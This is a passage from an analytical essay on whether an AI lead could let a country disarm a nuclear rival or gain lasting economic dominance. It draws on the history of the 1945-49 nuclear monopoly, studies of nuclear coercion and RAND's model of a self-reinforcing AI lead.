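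The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it moves. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz points out that someone must pass the location to a weapon, which then needs time to arrive. On open ground, the area where a launcher could be grows with the square of both its speed and the time since anyone last saw it, so doubling the speed quadruples the area. Faster launcher trucks and decoys don't require advanced AI, yet both can undo much of the benefit of better image analysis. Decoys give the attacker more vehicles to track and less confidence that any one of them is real.

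Surprise would help the attacker far more, because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where they are fixed targets. In a crisis, the launchers would disperse and be much harder to hit. A government that feared a surprise attack could keep more of them on the road permanently, though this would cost more and make accidents more likely.

### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest targets. An attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other signals. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but the ocean distorts it and noise from ships drowns it out. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

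Pimpale expects an attacker to combine several methods. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers might detect a submarine at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow it. In his longer essay, Pimpale concedes that none of these methods is decisive alone and that several have hard physical limits. He still estimates there that an attacker could learn to locate enough submarines within two to four years if AI greatly sped up the design and deployment of sensors.

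Specialists who have studied the problem are more sceptical. *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found a real improvement only from AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for submarines, and that improvement was gradual. The paper considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) adds that a country can use the sensors and drones that hunt submarines to protect its own submarines from pursuers.

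Others are less confident. A CSIS article argues that new methods that don't rely on sound could expose missile submarines, and CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* describes a contest between better detection and quieter, more numerous submarines. Sanchez's study challenges Pimpale most directly because it finds no real improvement from satellites, which Pimpale's argument depends on for searching the open ocean. But a forecast covering decades may not hold if AI makes research many times faster.

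The United States has tracked a rival's submarines before. For part of the Cold War, noisy Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, and American microphones on the seabed picked them up. In the mid-1980s, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet said his forces knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that the US Navy tracked them better than most people realise, but say it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. The Soviet navy eventually adapted, and Pimpale believes the United States has since lost this ability to track submarines.

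The difficulty of finding submarines also depends on which country leads in AI. The United States has fourteen nuclear-armed missile submarines, according to the Hoover Institution, and sends them into the open ocean. If China led, it would have to search most of the world's seas. China and Russia keep their submarines close to home, so if the United States led, it would know roughly where to look but would have to operate in waters its rival defends. Either attacker would need to find every submarine, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

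### Command and communications

An attacker might block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. The American command system has more than 150 components, including early-warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI doesn't help much against these bunkers, because they are hard to destroy even once found.

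Winter-Levy thinks cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Unlike the undefended company networks in AISI's simulations, nuclear command systems are probably among any country's best-protected networks, with separate channels and different software. Parts of them may not be digital at all. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

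Pimpale also thinks an attacker is unlikely to disable a launch-on-warning system completely. He expects cyber attacks to cause confusion and delay, which could keep missiles in their silos until the attacker's warheads arrived. Delay is much less useful against a submarine that nobody can find. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have given local commanders authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and the leadership did not respond. Killing the leadership also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because it removes the people who could surrender.

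### Missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of destroying a warhead. If every shot is independent, firing four at one warhead stops it about 96% of the time. At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors can cover 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is only 63%.

Firing far more interceptors would improve the defence. For a 99% chance of stopping all of 100 warheads, it would need to fire 12 at each, or 1,200 in total. By Pimpale's figures, an interceptor costs about $70 million today and could cost about $3 million with AI. But each one also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. The total for interceptors and silos would therefore fall from $109 billion to $29 billion, which is less than a fourfold drop even though the interceptors themselves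 would be 23 times cheaper.

Pimpale suggests storing interceptors in groups to share the cost of silos and fitting many small interceptors to each missile, which would save more. Decoys would push the cost back up, because in space a light decoy can travel just like a warhead. If nine indistinguishable decoys accompanied each real warhead, the defence would need 12,000 interceptors instead of 1,200. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data about the rival's decoys. Winter-Levy points out that the rival can spoil this data by running misleading missile tests.

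The greatest uncertainty is about defences in orbit. Pimpale thinks 100,000 space-based interceptors could cost roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The systems differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the 175-fold gap shows how much Pimpale's plan depends on savings that nobody has demonstrated. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo like the one Russia is developing, or a bomb that agents had hidden in the country.

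### How many weapons would survive

Pimpale's best reply to these objections is that no part of the attack has to be perfect. If the first strike destroys most of the weapons and cyber attacks delay the rest, missile defence only has to stop a few. Whether this works depends on how many weapons survive the first strike.

Suppose the rival has 100 launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. The average number of survivors is 100 times the chance of missing. The chance of destroying them all is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 100th power.

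| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 launchers has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. If the rival doubles its launchers to 200, that chance falls to 13%. A missile defence much larger than any that exists today might cope with the missiles from five surviving trucks, but one surviving submarine with 200 warheads would be much harder to defend against.

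In practice, failures would be correlated, because if one decoy fools the attacker's software, similar decoys will probably fool it everywhere. This correlation makes complete success more likely but also makes a failed attack much worse. In the extreme case, the attack has a 95% chance of destroying every launcher and a 5% chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of complete success rises from 0.6% to 95%. In the remaining 5% of cases, the attacker has started a nuclear war against an intact arsenal.

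They also limit what better weapons can achieve. If there is a 5% chance that the rival has found a trick that defeats the whole plan, no improvement in accuracy can raise the chance of success above 95%. Firing twice at each launcher has the same weakness. If the two shots were independent, the second would raise the chance of destroying each launcher from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of destroying all 100 to 78%. But if the first shot failed because it hit a decoy, the second will hit the decoy too.

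An attacker could test for such flaws, but it cannot rehearse against all of the rival's real submarines, launchers and command networks at once. It could rely on simulations, but these reproduce only what it already knows about the rival and might leave out countermeasures that the rival has kept secret. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI may help military deception more than it helps detection and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

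Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To act on this, the president would have to believe it and risk the country's cities on an untested plan. Some leaders might do so if they thought the alternative was certain defeat. But leaders have held back when the danger was much smaller, as the United States did when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

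### Whether design is what makes weapons expensive

Pimpale forecasts a tenfold saving by assuming that most of the cost of military hardware comes from intellectual work, which AI can do cheaply. His evidence comes from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales for another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the direct cost of building and launching rockets.

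If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, but building and launching cost the same as before, the rockets' total cost would fall to between 31% and 51% of its old level, a two- to threefold saving. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by roughly 70% to 80%.

Pimpale argues that much of this direct cost actually pays for intellectual work. For example, a star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, which the maker has to recover from few sales. This is a fair point, but it also suggests that large orders would lower the price without AI. A programme that built thousands of interceptors would spread the design cost over so many units that AI could save little more on each one.

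AI would account for only part of the saving on interceptors. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could already build the $70 million interceptor for about a quarter of the price. If so, AI would account for the fall from about $17.5 million to $3 million, a factor of about six. He adds that manufacturing knowledge is often unwritten and therefore hard for AI to learn, and that even an extremely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. Better robots could reduce manufacturing costs further, but his forecast does not depend on them.

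Automated design alone therefore seems unlikely to cut all costs tenfold. Smaller savings are much more plausible and could still pay for better surveillance or a larger missile defence, but they would not obviously reverse the cost-exchange ratio.

### Whether a lead would last long enough

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead. Today's American lead of six to nine months is much shorter. Even the two-year lead at the top of Anthropic's target would only match the low end of his estimate.

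The leader mainly needs to finish before its rival has adequate countermeasures, and may not need to stay ahead for the whole period. Suppose the leader needs 36 months to build its satellites and interceptors, and the rival notices the work after 12. If the rival can protect its launchers with decoys and tunnels in another 12 months, it will be ready a year before the leader. But if the rival depends on submarines that the new sensors can detect, and needs ten years to replace them, it will be vulnerable from month 36 to month 132. In this example, slow shipbuilding causes the eight years of vulnerability, and the rival's lag in AI hardly matters.

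A long lead in AI would still help a country overcome its rival's countermeasures. Pimpale expects the leader to find answers to them faster than the rival can develop new ones. But the rival has an easier task, because it needs to keep only enough weapons hidden to do unacceptable harm, and netting, decoys and extra tunnels do not require frontier AI.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast progress could change their conclusion. They compare how quickly AI gives the leader new military capabilities with how quickly rivals adapt. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, the leader could gain "windows of vulnerability", their term for periods when a rival's forces are exposed because the rival has not yet adapted.

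They are most concerned about AI that analyses data the leader already collects. A rival can see new satellites and underwater sensors and has time to react, but it would get no warning if software suddenly became able to find mobile launchers in existing images. This is the most plausible way for a lead of months to threaten part of a nuclear arsenal. The attacker would still have to deal with any submarines at sea, and its leaders would have to trust software that had only just been invented. Winter-Levy expects political caution and slow institutions to delay the use of even a sudden breakthrough.

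A successful disarming strike is therefore very unlikely with a lead of six to nine months, and unlikely with a lead of two years unless AI speeds up factories as well as research. An attacker would have better odds against a small arsenal kept mostly at fixed bases.

### Doubt, larger arsenals and launch on warning

An AI lead could affect nuclear relations long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. Strategists disagree about the value of destroying only part of a rival's arsenal. Many academics think that destroying 90% of it achieves little, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, if a country could greatly reduce its losses, its threats would be more believable, and its rival might back down sooner in a crisis.

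The rival might instead build more weapons, or change how it controls them. It could send more launchers out of their bases, prepare to launch on warning, or let junior commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Goldstein and Salib also discuss "dead hand" systems, which would launch automatically unless someone regularly told them not to. These measures make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of launching by mistake.

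Mistakes of this kind have come close to causing disaster. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and told his superiors so. If a country must launch within a few minutes or lose its weapons, an officer in his position has less time to question the warning, and a fully automatic system would have no officer to question it.

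The country with the lead would share these dangers. Making its rival fear a disarming strike might give it some bargaining power, but would also make an accidental attack on it more likely. It could also face new threats. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a state could use automated nuclear systems for aggression, for instance by invading a neighbour and threatening automatic retaliation if anyone intervened. Such threats are usually hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, but automation might make them more credible.

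Much of this could happen even if the leader never intended to attack. New submarines and missiles take years to build, so rivals would have to decide early how to respond to what the leader's satellites, drones and interceptors might do. Some might try to sabotage the leader's AI projects instead. Pimpale sees little prospect of a treaty, because a leader has no reason to accept limits that help only its rival. Pimpale may underestimate the leader's interest in avoiding an accidental war.

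### Why AI could make governments more careful

Horowitz argues that much of the writing on AI and nuclear risk assumes that governments will behave carelessly. Military leaders want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, and they know that AI can fail in unfamiliar situations. They also have very little real data for training a system to recognise a nuclear attack. These are good reasons for governments to keep people in charge of launch decisions. In 2022 the United States committed to doing so, and in 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

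The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means in practice or how to check it. Human control adds little protection if the person approves whatever the machine recommends.

Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience with AI. At first, they may trust it too much and stop looking for its errors. After accidents or disappointments, they may trust it too little and ignore useful warnings. With enough experience, their trust should match what the systems can do. AI could then make nuclear war less likely, for instance by detecting a launch sooner and giving leaders more time to think. But if AI progresses very quickly, governments may have to make decisions about it before they have much experience with it.

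Horowitz thinks a government's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends most on how confident it is that its weapons would survive an attack. Confident governments can keep slower, more reliable systems, while those that feel vulnerable have more reason to automate. He suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might find automation relatively tempting, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may come from its weakness in conventional forces. If he is right, an American lead that seemed to threaten China's submarines and launchers would make Beijing more willing to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces.

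## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 achieved

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to the Cold War Museum, the Soviet test came three to five years sooner than American experts had predicted, so they had expected a lead of about seven to nine years. This period is the best historical evidence on whether a rival gives way to a country with a much more powerful weapon.

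### How few bombs there were

The monopoly was much weaker than most people knew. The stockpile figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column shows how many bombs American planners or commanders thought a war against the Soviet Union would require.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs thought necessary |
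|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | no estimate |
| 1946 | 9 | 196, in an early planning study |
| 1947 | 13 | about 400 |
| 1948 | 50 | at least 200, according to the head of Strategic Air Command |
| 1949 | 170 | 133, in the war plan Trojan |

*U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) gives higher stockpile figures, including 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949, but in both series the United States added most of the bombs after 1947. The estimate of 400 comes from *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002), which reports that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned how few bombs he had.

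Even these bombs were not ready to use. In early 1948, a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one, and when tension over Berlin rose that March, the only trained team was in the Pacific preparing for a test. Planners doubted they could assemble 20 bombs in 30 days. The Air Force had about 35 bombers modified to carry them and, in January 1948, six trained crews. By January 1949 it had more than 120 modified bombers.

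Secrecy slowed the work further. War planners did not know the size of the stockpile, so they could call for 196 bombs when the country had no more than nine. The manufacturer of the new B-45 bomber delivered an aircraft that could not hold an atomic bomb because nobody had told the company how big the bomb was. The Cold War Museum says planners also had too little intelligence about their targets to pick out particular sites for the 1946 plan Pincher, so they chose 30 cities.

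The United States therefore took more than three years after its first bomb to build a force that could attempt its war plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb within months of that. But the Soviet Union also needed time to build an arsenal. If it took as long as the United States had, the American advantage in usable weapons began around 1949 and lasted until about 1953, when the American stockpile passed 1,000, so the advantage was greatest almost entirely after the monopoly had ended.

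### What the Soviet Union conceded

The monopoly did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Communist governments tightened their hold on Poland, Hungary and Romania, and in February 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. To reverse this, the United States would have needed compellence as well as deterrence. Compellence means forcing an adversary to do something or to undo what it has done. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that people who value nuclear superiority confuse the two, and assume that weapons that can prevent an attack can also extract concessions.

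The United States also failed to reach a deal on the bomb itself. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all the world's atomic resources. The Americans would give up their bombs only once inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on existing bombs first and objected to the inspections, and the talks deadlocked. Stalin had reason to wait, because he had ordered an all-out bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima.

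In June 1948, with the monopoly in its third year, Soviet forces cut the road, rail and water routes into West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain in July. The American and British public took them as a reminder that only the United States had the atomic bomb, but none of these aircraft could carry one. The first unit able to do so arrived in July 1949, after the crisis had ended. American and British aircraft supplied the city until Moscow reopened the routes in May 1949.

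The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade, but it may have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting down the transport aircraft. The Soviet Union had many other reasons to avoid a new war, including the loss of more than 20 million people in the Second World War. The Americans were cautious too. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, wanted to send an armed convoy to Berlin, but Truman let him plan one only as a last resort.

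Winston Churchill claimed in March 1949 that all of Europe would already have become communist without the American bomb. This cannot be checked without knowing whether Stalin wanted to invade. There is better evidence that the bomb let the United States bring its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe, which is a more modest achievement. Its air forces shrank from 2.25 million people to about 300,000 in less than two years. The Pincher planners expected 17 allied divisions to face 113 Soviet divisions and another 84 from Soviet satellites. West European governments could not afford an army large enough to close that gap, and the American bomb gave them some reason to think the alliance they joined in April 1949 could protect them without one.

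### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans argued for preventive war while the Soviet Union had no bomb. Before 1949 the United States had few bombs itself, which was a good reason to reject the idea but cannot be the whole explanation. In April 1946, air officers planning the atomic force wrote that the United States was unlikely to attack any country that had not attacked it first. Most officers did not know how few bombs there were, because the number was secret, so the shortage probably did not lead them to this view. By 1949 the country had more bombs than the war plan Trojan required, and it still did not attack. The shortage was also partly a choice, because officials felt little urgency and did not want to stockpile an outdated bomb design. A government that intended to attack would probably have built bombs faster.

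The United States had enough bombs for its plan to attack 70 Soviet cities, but a military review in 1949 concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. According to the review, the attack would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight, because it would seem to confirm what their government had told them about its enemies.

Fear of a conventional war in Europe explains more of American restraint, because it applied throughout the monopoly. The Soviet Union could not hit American cities, but it could threaten Western Europe, which the United States cared about almost as much. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of the continent, with allied troops escaping from French and Italian ports. An American attack could have started the war that the bomb was supposed to prevent, and allies would have suffered most of the damage.

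Domestic politics also constrained Truman, who wanted a balanced budget and faced an election in 1948. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike. But the public seems to have objected to starting a war rather than to using the bomb in one. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, found considerable support in America and Europe for preparing to use it.

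Truman's moral position was similar. He kept the bombs in civilian custody because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one, but he assured Forrestal that he would authorise their use if necessary. In 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. The United States had nearly 300 bombs by then, so he was not just making an excuse for weakness. It is hard to tell how much his scruples mattered, because the military case for attacking was never strong enough to test them.

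### The statistics on nuclear coercion

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) tested whether nuclear weapons help compel other states to meet demands more generally. It compared how often states with and without nuclear weapons got their way in more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something from another under threat of force. The paper's theory is that nuclear threats rarely work because the weapons are of little use for seizing territory and using them as punishment would badly damage the user's own interests.

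*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book that followed, reports that of 210 threats, those by nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time and those by other states 32%. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, its threats succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 33% for threats by states without them.

Nuclear states succeeded only ten times, which implies that they made about 50 threats. With so few cases, a gap of 12 percentage points would appear roughly one time in ten even if nuclear weapons made no difference. The figures are poor evidence that the bomb makes threats less effective, but better evidence that it doesn't make them much more effective, provided that nuclear and non-nuclear states made similar demands of similar opponents.

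Comparing how often threats succeed may understate the advantage of having nuclear weapons. Suppose a nuclear state demands a whole province and gets it half the time, while a state without nuclear weapons demands a border village and also gets it half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the nuclear state gains far more. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* add that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could also bias the comparison.

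Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He reasons that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one, so its opponent has more reason to back down. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from his later book, puts the better-armed state's chance of achieving its basic goals at more than ten times its opponent's.

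The 52 pairings come from only 20 crises, as South Asian Voices notes, so they are far from 52 independent tests. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result disappeared when they made reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model.

The studies disagree partly because Sechser and Fuhrmann count only successful demands, whereas Kroenig also lets a state win by defending what it already has. Kroenig's data cover only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so they leave out the American monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures for states with a monopoly are therefore closer to the American position of 1945 to 1949, while Kroenig's are closer to an AI race in which both sides have the technology but one has more of it or a better version.

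Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, explain why both comparisons may fail to measure what nuclear weapons contribute. A government that knows it is weaker can give way before a crisis begins, so the crises that do happen tend to involve evenly matched opponents and reveal little about the value of the weapons. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to give way beforehand, and a large nuclear advantage should help. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time.

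Soviet leaders knew about the American bomb when they chose to blockade Berlin, so they had presumably already judged that the United States would not use it over access to a city. A secret advance in AI might be different, because a rival could not have taken it into account before acting. But the leading country would have to reveal enough of the advance to make its threat believable.

### HMS Dreadnought

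Britain gained a different kind of lead in December 1906, when HMS Dreadnought entered service. The battleship had ten heavy guns where earlier ones usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. It outclassed every other battleship afloat, including those in Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world. This reduced the value of Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany a chance to compete in a category where Britain led by one ship.

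Germany began building its first dreadnought in 1907 and had it in service by October 1909, less than three years after Britain's Dreadnought. Britain kept its naval superiority because it could afford more of the new ships, and it still had more of them when war broke out in 1914. Britain's lead in design imposed some costs on Germany, which had to widen the Kiel Canal for larger ships. Britain could not have kept its old fleet from becoming obsolete by waiting, since the United States and Japan were already planning ships with similar armament.

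The American armed forces could face the same problem with AI. If AI makes large numbers of cheap drones more effective, it may reduce the value of carriers and crewed aircraft, where the United States has its largest lead.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An atomic bomb had one military use, and using it meant a major war. AI is general-purpose, so the leader can use it every day in laboratories, offices and intelligence agencies without threatening anyone. A four-year lead in AI could therefore be worth far more than the nuclear monopoly was, even if it produced no more concessions. It would also give the leader many small ways to pressure a rival, such as cyber operations, that are more believable than a threat to destroy a city.

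AI is also easier to copy, which helps both the leader and its followers. The leader can run thousands of copies of a new model as soon as it has the chips, whereas the United States had only 13 bombs two years after the first test. Soviet spies obtained details of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could use them. A country that steals or distils a model may already own enough chips to run it. A four-year lead would be much harder to keep in AI than it was in nuclear weapons.

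Hiroshima showed every government what the bomb could do. Within weeks of the Soviet test, American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from it, so Washington knew that its monopoly was over. By contrast, no single test would reveal that a country had built AGI, or when a rival had matched it. The leader could therefore keep an advance secret. That would help in a surprise attack, but a secret advance, like a secret cyber weapon, would make a poor threat. The leader could also go on making threats after its advantage had gone.

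AI may speed up its own improvement, and this difference could weaken the lesson of 1945 to 1949 more than any other. Bombs did not help to make more bombs, so the Soviet Union could catch up by doing what the United States had already done. If AI sped up research enough, a follower could repeat every step and still fall further behind. The leader might eventually gain the overwhelming force that the United States lacked in 1948, but it would still have to turn better models into weapons. And unlike the Soviet Union of the 1940s, China and Russia can retaliate against American cities.

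## Economic growth and leverage over other countries

The atomic bomb won the United States few concessions and did nothing for American farms and factories. A lead in AI could give a country power through the economy. It might make the country richer, so that it can afford more of everything, including weapons. It might also make other countries depend on its technology, which it could withhold to hurt them. Either effect could occur without the other. A country could use AI very productively at home but sell little of it abroad, or it could control a technology its customers need without being richer than they are.

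### What three years of faster growth would be worth

Suppose two economies start at the same size and the follower grows by 3% a year. If AI raises the leader's growth to 5%, its economy after three years is (1.05 ÷ 1.03)³ times the follower's, or about 6% larger. If AI raises the leader's growth to 23%, its economy is about 70% larger after three years.

| Time for which only the leader grows faster | Gap at 5% against 3% | Gap at 23% against 3% |
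|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1% | 11% |
| 1 year | 2% | 19% |
| 2 years | 4% | 43% |
| 3 years | 6% | 70% |

A 6% larger economy would barely change the military balance. With a 70% larger one, the leader could match the defence budget of a rival that spends 3% of its output on defence by spending less than 1.8% of its own. But the United States has little power over Russia even with an economy fifteen times as large. Starting from equality, the leader would have to grow 23% a year for about 15 years to reach a similar ratio.

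If AI keeps growth high, both economies grow at 23% once the follower has the same AI, and the leader stays 70% ahead. If AI raises output only once, say by 20%, the follower eventually gets the same increase and the gap closes, though the leader keeps whatever it built with the extra income in the meantime.

The evidence for either growth rate is thin. The lower one is two extra points a year. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulates an economy that embraces AI agents and finds that it grows 3.8 points faster each year between 2025 and 2045 than one that uses AI only as a tool. Over three years this would open a gap of about 11%. The estimate assumes that someone has solved the safety problems of autonomous agents. RAND also puts the economy with agents at nearly four times the size of the other by 2045, although 3.8 extra points a year compound to only about 2.1 times. Averaging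 might explain some of the difference, because a few runs with very fast growth raise the average size of the economy more than the average growth rate.

The case for 23% is purely theoretical. Aschenbrenner expects growth of tens of percent a year once robots do physical work, but no large economy has sustained such a rate. Software alone might produce such growth briefly. Suppose half of all work is done at a desk, AI does all of it for free, and everyone who did it moves immediately into physical work. Output could then at most double. An economy growing at 23% while its rival grows at 3% would reach that limit in about four years. People don't change jobs that quickly, and physical work also needs machines, so three years at 23% seems very unlikely without capable robots.

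### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

These calculations assume that the leader's extra growth does not depend on the size of its lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, drops that assumption and asks when a temporary lead in AGI becomes permanent. A "decisive economic advantage" in this sense is a self-reinforcing gap between two economies that grows until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance. The term refers only to resources and does not imply that the richer country could make the poorer one obey.

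RAND published the model in February 2026. It has two economies, each producing a single good from capital and labour, and AI agents count as extra workers. Each agent does the work of one to 16 people. The upper figure is for an agent that works about four times as many hours as a person and gets four times as much done per hour. In the model, AGI can replace people at every task, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

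Three gaps separate the leader from the follower: how good their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two, so a gap of 1 means the leader is at 2.7 times the follower's level and a gap of 2 means 7.4 times. Gaps tend to close, because the follower copies the leader's technology and builds up its own industry. But better AI encourages wider deployment, which gives developers experience that helps them improve the AI.

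If hardware is plentiful, the technology gap T and the deployment gap D change at these yearly rates:

- change in T = b × D − t × T
- change in D = c × T − d × D

Here t and d are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, b is how strongly deployment improves technology, and c is how strongly technology encourages deployment. The lead reinforces itself if b × c is greater than t × d.

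Suppose t and d are both 0.14, which would halve each gap in about five years if nothing else acted on it. Then t × d is about 0.02, and the lead starts to reinforce itself once b and c reach 0.15 each. The gaps would then take about 70 years to double. If b and c were 0.5 each, the gaps would double in about two years. A self-reinforcing lead can therefore stay harmless for a lifetime or become overwhelming within a decade, depending on b and c, which Sytsma acknowledges nobody has been able to measure.

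A shortage of chips or data centres limits how far the leader can get ahead in deployment. That may protect the follower, but the leader, being richer, can also spend more on new hardware. If it does so fast enough, the shortage hurts the follower more than the leader, and the lead reinforces itself through investment. Slow capital markets delay this but don't prevent it. Finally, the leader alone might have an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap grows by itself.

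Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In each run, the leader got a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which a boost from outside the model pushed its technology, deployment and hardware ahead. The length of this boost is not the same as a lead measured by comparing release dates. A strong boost lasting 24 months puts the leader about seven times ahead in each area. The table shows the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

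| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share by 16 to 20 percentage points but hardly affected whether the economies diverged, since the gap closed in about a fifth of runs however long the head start was. In the remaining runs the gap reinforced itself but grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

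These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma let the rate at which the technology gap changes on its own range evenly from closing at 0.30 a year to growing at 0.50 a year, so roughly five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion by assumption. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Among the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, the follower caught up in more than half, and only 82, or about 5%, ended with a hundredfold gap.

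The figure of 0.50 comes from guesses that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. If only a tenth remained, the maximum would be about 0.2. The model also keeps the follower's catch-up rate constant, however far behind it falls. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit.

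The follower might also try to stop the leader. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research, starting when the leader was five times richer. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 6.2% of those with one. Real governments would presumably react sooner, and they might form alliances, which the model leaves out.

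The 5% figure may be the most useful result. The model assumes that AI can reliably do every job a person can, which is about as favourable to the leader as assumptions get. Even so, an early lead rarely turned into extreme dominance unless AI progress sped up further AI research.

### Inventing a technology and using it widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks that people who study technological competition pay too much attention to who invents things. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies were the ones that spread them through the whole economy. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most science-intensive industries of the time, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to American firms adopting machine tools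 across many industries, and to American colleges training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could work with them.

A technology takes time to spread because firms have to reorganise around it. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note that factories first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power. Factories made larger gains later, when they gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout. Pruet and colleagues think AI may be at a similar stage. They roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million dedicated AI chips, enough to produce in a single day several times the text of all the books ever written. They say output on this scale has not yet changed the foundations of national power.

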